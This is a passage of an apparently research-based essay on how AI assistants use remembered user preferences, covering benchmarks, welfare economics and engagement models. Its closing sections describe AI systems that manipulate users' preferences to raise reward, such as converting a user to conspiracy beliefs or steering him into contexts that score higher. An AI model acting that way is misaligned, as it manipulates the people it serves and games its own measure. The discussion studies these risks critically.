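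Comparisons within a model support the conclusion better. In both model families that Yoon and colleagues tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. But the added instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences by 74 percentage points and its use of suitable ones by only four, so the two rates don't have to rise and fall together. With the instruction, reasoning also became an advantage for the Qwen3 model they tested.

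A language model judged whether each response reflected each preference, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 300. Errors at that rate couldn't produce figures like 86%, but false positives could account for much of the 13% that remained for Gemini 3 Pro. The cases were also designed to be clear-cut. For example, most people can tell from the genre of the letter alone that a loan application shouldn't be funny.

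### Noticing a situation and writing for it

In everyday requests, the clues to whether a preference applies are subtler. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations with the same stored preference and request wording but different circumstances. The preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. For example, a user who likes only mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order. In one situation, the user is eating alone, and in the other, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

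Each model took two tests on the same pairs. In the first, it chose among four ready-made replies: one that followed the preference, two that departed from it, and one off topic. In the second, it wrote its own answers, and another language model judged them. The model succeeded on a pair only if its written answers used the preference in the situation where it applied, left it out in the other, and suited the circumstances both times.

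| Model | Chose well in both situations | Wrote well in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
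| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Every model beat the 12.5% success rate expected from choosing at random, so its choices depended at least partly on the situation. No model succeeded on even a fifth of the scored pairs when writing its own answers, but those answers had to meet more conditions, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. A better comparison uses only the pairs on which a model had chosen correctly both times. On those pairs, the model still used the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time, so models mostly failed to write the right reply even when they could recognize it.

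One pair is about a user whose stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else. The user is at a market and wants help choosing a drink. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending a pour-over when the user's wristband held plenty of credit, and the reply recommending the house drip coffee when there was only enough credit for the self-serve urn. But when it wrote its own answer for the low-credit case, it advised skipping the urn, spending the money on food and walking to another coffee shop. The judge counted this as a failure because the answer followed the preference and didn't suit the user's limited credit.

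That verdict is debatable. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may well prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn, and plenty of people would give a friend the same advice. If many pairs are like this one, the success rates understate how sensible the answers were.

Lu and colleagues also dropped any pair in which either answer hedged by offering one version that used the preference and one that didn't, without committing to either (e.g. "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company"). The prompt included the circumstances, so a hedged answer leaves the user to make a decision that the model could have made. Excluding hedged answers and invalid outputs removed between 6% and 18% of each model's pairs. A user might not mind a hedged answer, but even if every excluded pair counted as a success, no model would score above about 30%.

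The quality of the labels is harder to judge, because language models wrote the situations and checked which of them called for the preference. The researchers revised the situations in 107 of a sample of 200 pairs, and two people then reviewed the sample. Both reviewers agreed with the original labels for 180 pairs and reversed them for 16. The researchers tested the models on the unrevised versions, so the share of faulty pairs in the full set could be higher than this sample suggests, but it would have to be very high to explain success rates below 20%.

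Lu and colleagues told the models that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the current task, but this instruction helped much less here than it did with the formal letters. GPT-6 Astra's success in writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the other four models that completed this test changed by less than five points, and two of them got worse. The recipient of a formal letter makes it obvious which preferences to drop, whereas in the coffee example the model has to connect the credit on the wristband to the price of a pour-over and then give up something the user cares about.

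A system may work better if it decides whether a preference applies before writing a response. Lu and colleagues gave a language model the preference, the request and the situation, and had it make three separate judgments, including whether the preference applied. The answer was yes in 88% of the situations that called for the preference and 25% of those that didn't. A system could remove the preference from the prompt whenever the answer is no. Without stored notes, GPT-6 Astra's answers scored 11 out of 100 for matching the user's preference. With the notes, they scored 78 where the preference belonged and 67 where it didn't.

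If the separate decision's mistakes were unrelated to the writer's, combining the two would give scores of about 70 and 25. This is a rough estimate, and a real system might do worse, but those scores would be a large improvement on 78 and 67. The design is a gate, as in a latent class model, with weights of zero or one.

### When the deciding fact is missing

PairPref always supplied the fact that determined which preference applied. TANGLE's requests leave that fact out, so there is no correct choice among the remembered preferences. For example, Greg asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster but doesn't say what he is doing tomorrow. A good answer would ask him or give advice for both cases.

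Yang and colleagues gave five models the complete set of relevant memories, mixed with six others on related subjects. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored each response from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: whether it identified the conflict, explained it, expressed suitable confidence, asked for the missing information, and stayed faithful to the memories. Conflicts over context were the easiest kind, with responses averaging about 15 out of 20, compared with between 10 and 11 for reversing habits.

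Every model scored lowest on asking about the conflict. On a balanced set of 60 conflicts, GPT-5.4 gave the five models an average of 3.3 out of 4 for noticing the conflict and 1.5 for asking about it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave them 3.0 and 1.7. Removing the six unrelated memories raised the total scores by less than one point out of 20, so those memories were a minor problem.

The low scores for asking don't all reflect mistakes, however, because the scoring ignored the effort of answering a question. A model that was 90% sure the work-and-home user was at work would be right not to ask, but would get 0 out of 4 for asking. The low scores for confidence are more worrying, because a model that doesn't ask should at least make clear what its advice depends on.

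Yang and colleagues also tried several fixed policies. One of them, majority vote, follows whichever preference more memories support. On the 193 conflicts over context, the vote was tied in 28% of cases, and in 72% the margin was at most one memory. A larger margin wouldn't help much, because a majority vote would still serve A at home, the same mistake the single profile makes.

A system that always asks or always gives conditional answers avoids an unfounded choice, but it doesn't necessarily explain what the choice depends on. Always asking also delays help with simple requests, and conditional answers get long when several facts are missing. A policy that became cautious when it found contradictory wording in the memories detected only 18% of the conflicts, since memories like "drank on Wednesday" and "declined on Friday" don't contradict each other on the surface.

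Yang and colleagues propose an alternative in which the model first records what is uncertain and then chooses one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask a question, recommend checking a source, put off the decision, or suggest a trial that the user can easily reverse. Its instructions are to pick the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be serious. It then writes a response that carries out that action.

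All three tested models matched their confidence to the evidence better with this policy than when they answered directly from the same memories. GPT-4o also asked better questions and stayed more faithful to the memories. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most on cases where habits reversed or sources disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the information that mattered for the decision, so its overall performance barely changed. For conflicts over context, Claude Sonnet 5 chose conditional advice 52% of the time. The policy is a reasonable default, but only one judge scored this comparison, and the policy's first stage prompts the model to look for what that judge rewards.

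A system that always gave conditional answers would avoid the worst mistakes on TANGLE, but PairPref would exclude its answers as hedging. Both treatments make sense, because the fact that decides which preference applies is missing in TANGLE and present in PairPref. A real assistant has to tell these situations apart, but neither benchmark mixes them, so these results don't show how well current models would do so.

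### Notes that state where a preference applies

If memory systems lose context, an obvious remedy is to record it in every note. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from PairPref's, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write notes with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status. The scope states where the claim applies. An order of oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only." The status shows whether the claim is active, has been replaced by a newer preference, or is something the user has asked the assistant to forget.

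The writer model reads the history together with the current request and passes on only the notes that matter for that request. A second model, with no special training, then answers. The notes were typically 515 tokens long, compared with almost 32,000 for the full history.

The team tested the system on 5,000 questions from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of long conversations with simulated users whose preferences may change. These are the shares of multiple-choice questions that two answering models got right:

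| Memory given to the answering model | Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem's notes | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Best competing short memory | 48.9% | 43.8% |
| HabitusMem's writer without the current request | 40.0% | 33.9% |
| HabitusMem trained without the extra fields | 52.4% | 46.5% |

The models did slightly better with the full history than with the notes, scoring 56.9% (Qwen3.5) and about 52% (DeepSeek V4 Flash). When they had to write their own answers, they did better with HabitusMem's notes, scoring 0.33 and 0.38 against 0.23 and 0.30 with the full history. Lu and colleagues suggest that answer options indicate the relevant preference, which a model can then find in the history. That would fit PairPref's gap between choosing and writing answers.

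The extra fields contributed only one or two percentage points. Most of the advantage came from showing the writer the current request, without which accuracy fell by about 14 points. HabitusMem works mainly by choosing what to pass on, much like the separate decision suggested above for PairPref. The training may also have underused the scope field, because the researchers assigned the scope "always" to every annotated preference they added to a training example.

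Small, controlled tests examined scope directly. In ten of them, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with a partner, then asked for a suggestion for time alone. The notes recorded the restriction every time. Qwen3.5 respected it in all ten cases, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in only two. With plain notes that lacked the fields, Qwen3.5 got seven right. Both models handled withdrawn preferences badly. The notes always marked them as withdrawn, but Qwen3.5 answered correctly in one case out of ten and DeepSeek V4 Flash in two.

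Ten cases are too few for precise rates, though a gap between ten and two is unlikely to be chance. Writing "at home only" beside a preference helps only if the answering model follows it, and some capable models don't. A developer could enforce the restriction in software by withholding any note whose scope doesn't match the current context. The system would then depend entirely on identifying that context, and a wrong guess would hide a preference the user wanted applied.

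On tasks that required tools, such as ordering dog food for a user who didn't name the brand, HabitusMem earned a higher average score than any other short memory, but it completed only 13% of tasks in all four attempts. Plain notes did about as well on these tasks, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash they did not differ significantly from the full format.

### How far simulated users limit the evidence

All the users in these studies are invented, so the benchmarks can show how models handle a conflict but not how often real users run into one. The tests probably contain far more conflicts than ordinary use does. In PairPref, half of the situations call for setting a preference aside. If only one in 20 real requests did, a model that wrongly applied the preference in 80% of those cases would make this mistake on 4% of all requests. Always following the stored preference would then be right 95% of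 the time.

Tests with simulated users can also make the task look easier or harder than it is with real ones. In CUPID, each simulated user kept giving feedback until the assistant had fully satisfied the preference. Real people often give up or settle for what they have, which makes their preferences harder to infer. But real assistants may have clues that these tests left out, such as the time of day, the open project or the previous message. A real user can also object to a bad answer, which gives the system another chance.

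Kim and colleagues used simulation to control how difficult each history was and to ensure that its conversations revealed the preference. Yoon and colleagues add that real profiles would raise privacy and consent problems. These are good reasons to use simulation in a diagnostic test, but researchers would still need a sample of consenting users to find out whether the diagnosis matters in practice.

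Model judges are a smaller concern for some results than for others. People checked the judge in BenchPreS directly. In TANGLE, two people who scored the same responses gave identical scores only 59% of the time but came within one point 86% of the time, so small differences there mean little. Nobody checked the judge of PairPref's written answers, so its figures for writing are the least certain. The multiple-choice results need no judge, and the models still followed the preference in the wrong situation between 11.5% and 57.4% of the time, although these figures depend on the machine-made labels.

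Comparisons that hold the users and the judge fixed are more trustworthy than any single percentage. The four memory systems processed the same conversations, and the instruction in BenchPreS changed how the same models behaved on the same letters. A biased judge could distort both sides of such a comparison, but it could create a 74-point gap only by favoring one side.

A developer could measure the problem in real use by showing consenting users the stored preferences available for a response and asking which should shape it. Doing this for a random sample of requests, including those that went well, would show how often a remembered preference doesn't apply. Asking before users see the response would keep its quality from influencing their judgment. A few hundred requests would be enough to tell whether the rate is closer to one in 20 or one in two.

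## Which preferences should count when a user's own conflict?

Identifying a user's preferences and the current context may not be enough to determine what a system should do. It is enough for the work-and-home user, because the detailed answer is right at work and the friendly one is right at home. But another user might watch short videos until two in the morning and regret it at breakfast. A latent class model could learn a late-night profile that predicts the watching and a morning profile that predicts the regret, but the developer would still have to decide which profile the system should serve at midnight.

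Better prediction can make things worse for this user. A single profile would mix some of the user's morning restraint into the midnight recommendations, but an accurate gate would remove it.

### Different circumstances or conflicting choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest telling the two cases apart by asking which conditions would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A diner is just as hungry whoever orders the meal, so hunger is part of the circumstances in which the person will experience the result. The time of choosing, however, can change when somebody else decides. If a person would decide at noon to be in bed by eleven but decides at eleven to stay up, the two choices concern the same night and contradict each other. Bernheim and Rangel call the time of choosing an *ancillary condition*, which affects a choice but which a planner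 acting for the person doesn't treat as part of the outcome.

By this test, the work-and-home user has no conflict. They will read the answer at work whoever picks it, and if asked at home, they would presumably still want a detailed answer for tomorrow's meeting. The late-night viewer does have a conflict, because they give different answers at noon and at midnight about what to do at midnight. Some conditions, such as tiredness, are hard to classify. Tiredness changes both how much a person enjoys a video and how well they judge whether to watch another, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about such cases.

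Some apparent conflicts are preferences about order. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) gives the example of wanting dessert only after the main course. Similarly, someone who wants half an hour of videos and then sleep will choose a video at 10:30 and bed at 11:00 without contradiction.

### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2. The user looks through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets no value from further items.

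Let v be the average value of an item to system 2 while it wants more, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user watched afterward because system 1 kept going. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

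| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Items per session | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts p to get the longest sessions will settle on 0.8, where the user gains nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length by changing only p always leaves the user with no gain, whatever the values of v, W and q, as long as v exceeds W. If the platform moves p past 0.8, the user abruptly quits, even though engagement had been rising until then.

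Long sessions can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, the user again watches five items, but the utility is 10 instead of 1. Padding the content, such as by replacing one short video with a series of instructional videos, can also lead the user to watch five items. With q = 0.8 and v = 1.2, the utility is back down to 1. Even a platform that only wants its users to be happy can't distinguish these cases by session length. A chatbot developer who counts messages has the same problem, since a long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that the first answer was unclear.

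Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking users how satisfied they were after a session and checking whether people visit less often as their sessions get longer. Platforms can also insert breaks, which give system 2 a chance to end the session. In the five-item session with p = 0.75, replacing a tenth of the items with breaks that have no value or appeal of their own raises the utility from 1 to about 1.7. With p = 0.1, the same breaks lower it from 3.9 to 3.7, because there is little compulsive watching to interrupt.

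Some evidence suggests that the gap between choices and satisfaction is real. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a study of Twitter in which users were more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions when political posts were selected by their stated preferences rather than by engagement.

However, the model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say that this is the perspective they take, and nothing in the mathematics supports it over the alternative. Besides being too lax when they act on impulse, people can be too strict with themselves when they deliberate.

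### Several rationales, and a cautious criterion

A better description of a user's choices doesn't necessarily settle which side of a conflict to favor. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains inconsistent choices with several rankings of the options, each of which applies to some of the menus a person faces. In one example, a diner picks chicken when the only other dish is steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings explain these choices, and the diner may switch between them because frog's legs suggest that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. In another, a person does the most moral thing available unless it would leave them too badly off, in which case they do what is best for themselves. Two rankings describe this behavior too, but an assistant can't determine from them which one to follow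 on the person's behalf.

With enough rankings, one can explain any behavior. Kalai and colleagues prove that choices among N options never require more than N − 1 rankings, so they look for the smallest number that works and regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. Even the smallest set may not match anyone's motives. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine, whichever of 16 wines are on offer, explaining their choices takes four rankings, although the real reason may be that they distrust the cheapest. A developer who finds that two profiles fit a user's choices therefore shouldn't assume that each one is a motive the user would defend.

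Bernheim and Rangel avoid motives altogether and rely on whatever the person's choices agree on. Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the late-night viewer ranks three plans for eleven o'clock, once in the afternoon and once when the time comes:

| Time of choosing | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
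| Afternoon | Bed now | One more video | Videos until two |
| Eleven o'clock | One more video | Videos until two | Bed now |

The user prefers one more video to watching until two at both times, so the criterion rules out the long session whenever the short one is available. It can't rank bed against one more video, because the user chooses each at some point, and it can't rank bed against watching until two either. A feed with autoplay and no natural stopping point makes it hard to stop after one more video, which removes the option that would have ruled out the long session. Restoring that option would help the user without anyone having to decide which of the conflicting preferences is right.

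The criterion never ranks options in a circle, and it never ranks an option a person chose below another that was available, unless the analyst has excluded that choice as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options.

But "never" is a hard standard for noisy data to meet. The work-and-home user picks B at work about 5% of the time, which would be enough to leave A and B unranked there. A developer would have to apply the criterion to estimated utilities instead of raw clicks, or set aside mistaken choices first. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be set aside when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the alternatives. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the street after checking for traffic in the wrong direction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly suggests that a system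 might ignore a change in someone's moral judgments if the person hadn't considered all the information.

Bernheim and Rangel object to resolving the remaining conflicts in favor of the side the user chooses more often, because the result depends on what one counts and people may decide best under rare conditions. Letting the user decide which side should have authority isn't neutral either, because they have to decide at a particular time. If they decide in the afternoon, the answer will reflect their afternoon preferences. Asking them when they are best placed to make such decisions raises the same problem.

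### What profiles, weights and questions do with a conflict

Discrete profiles let a user see the conflict between their preferences. Someone who reads "after eleven: short videos, no interruptions" can approve the profile or delete it. But a user who reads it over lunch doesn't want the videos then, so a veto would let their daytime preferences override their late-night ones. It is better to ask for approval at both times. If the user approves the profile in the afternoon and again late at night, the system can use it with some confidence. If the answers differ, the difference shows that the user is conflicted about this preference, which click records alone would not have shown.

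Continuous weights settle the conflict with a number that the user may never see. Suppose that in the afternoon the user prefers going to bed over watching one more video by 3 units of utility, but at eleven at night prefers the video by 2. If the late-night preferences get weight w, the system favors bed when 3(1 − w) > 2w, or w < 0.6. Now suppose 80% of the recorded choices come from late at night because the user mostly opens the app then. A model that weights every record equally will set w at roughly 0.8 and recommend the video. This makes the judgment about the user's welfare depend on their schedule, through the frequency rule that Bernheim and Rangel criticize.

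Defenders of continuous weights can answer that every method weights the two sides, since even deleting a profile sets its weight to zero. With an explicit weight, a developer can test other values, publish the one in use and give the user a slider. This is a good answer if the developer does these things, but the slider would still work only if the afternoon and late-night utilities were measured on the same scale.

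When an assistant asks a user which preference to follow, the user's preferences at that moment determine the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Asking her again wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the assistant already has two clear answers. Nor can the assistant calculate the value of asking, because the formula needs a single utility function to score the responses and Alice has supplied two.

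The best argument for asking in the moment is that only the present user knows what has changed. Alice may have recovered, or may be celebrating a birthday. A user who chooses in advance avoids temptation, but may underestimate how much something will matter when the time comes. A reasonable compromise is to ask ahead of time, follow that answer by default, and let the user override it with a small extra effort. That would respect Alice's first request and still let her change her mind.

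A system can also learn what its user really wants from the user's small efforts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-part model to users who try to train a recommendation algorithm by declining some of what it offers. For example, a listener may want calm music while working but find it hard to turn off a favorite singer. This is a conflict, whereas really wanting the singer in the evening is an ordinary difference between contexts. If the singer's songs hold the listener's attention three times as long as calm music does, an algorithm that maximizes listening time would stop recommending them only if the listener declined more than two thirds of them.

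Each refusal also means giving up a song the listener would have enjoyed somewhat. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, while the algorithm trains the others to suit its own objective. Adding a button that takes a little effort to press and is useful only as a signal greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look, because they can show that they don't want something without leaving. The result is theoretical, but such a button would be easy to try.

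### Steering the user toward an easier context

The conflict gets harder to resolve if the system can change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which each action can affect both the world and the preferences used to evaluate later actions. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing has a reward of -100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing has a reward of 100. If the system maximizes reward as measured by Bob's preferences at each moment, converting him is worthwhile from the third step onward.

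A system that serves several contexts can have a milder form of this incentive. With perfect answers, the work-and-home user gets a utility of 2 at work and 1 at home, or 1.5 on average if the contexts are equally common. Suppose the user switches context with probability 0.1 after each message, and the assistant starts ending its work replies with offers to continue the task. If this halves the chance of leaving the work context, the user sends two thirds of their messages there, and the system's score, the average utility, rises to 1.67 although its answers are no better.

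The extra 0.17 may not mean anything, either. Choices don't determine the zero point of utility, so a developer could just as well add 2 to every answer's utility at home. Home would then score higher than work, and the same system, which maximizes total estimated utility across contexts, could steer the user away from work because of an arbitrary constant.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change, and find a problem with every one. Five of them show the range:

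| Whose preferences judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards changing the user, as with Bob |
| The user's at the end | Permits any influence the user comes to approve of |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on them |
| All of them, by unanimous agreement | Often permits only doing nothing |

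These objectives also show why developers should separate circumstances from conflicts first. If a developer treated the move from work to home as a change of preferences, a system following the third objective would always give detailed answers to anyone whose first session was at work. Treating the location as part of the situation avoids this.

The unanimity rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, but it compares each policy with doing nothing. It would let a video app improve the quality of its videos if both sides of the user preferred that, but it wouldn't let the app lock at eleven. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that such a rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people. It proposes limits on influence instead. One restricts how much conflict a system may cause between a person's short-term wants and longer-term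 values. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, wouldn't have preferred a readily available alternative.

These two limits aren't enough. In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Eventually she eats fast food without guilt, so she has no inner conflict and nothing to regret. *Constructive Alignment* also calls for limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, which would protect Alice. Somebody would still have to decide how large a shift to allow, and a good health coach might need to exceed that limit.

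It is unclear how much personalization adds to the influence any assistant has. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model without personalization, and others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or a survey they had filled in. Several of the changes in how people interacted with the model came mainly from repeated use, not personalization. This is mildly reassuring about stored profiles, though five days is a short time to change what somebody wants. It also suggests that deleting the profiles wouldn't stop an assistant from influencing its users.

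Developers can remove at least one incentive to steer the user by measuring the system's performance separately in each context and weighting the results by the shares of work and home messages from before the system was introduced. In the example above, the score would stay at 1.5 however much time the user spent at work. The shares would need updating if the user took a more demanding job, and developers would have to judge whether the job or the system had caused the extra work messages.
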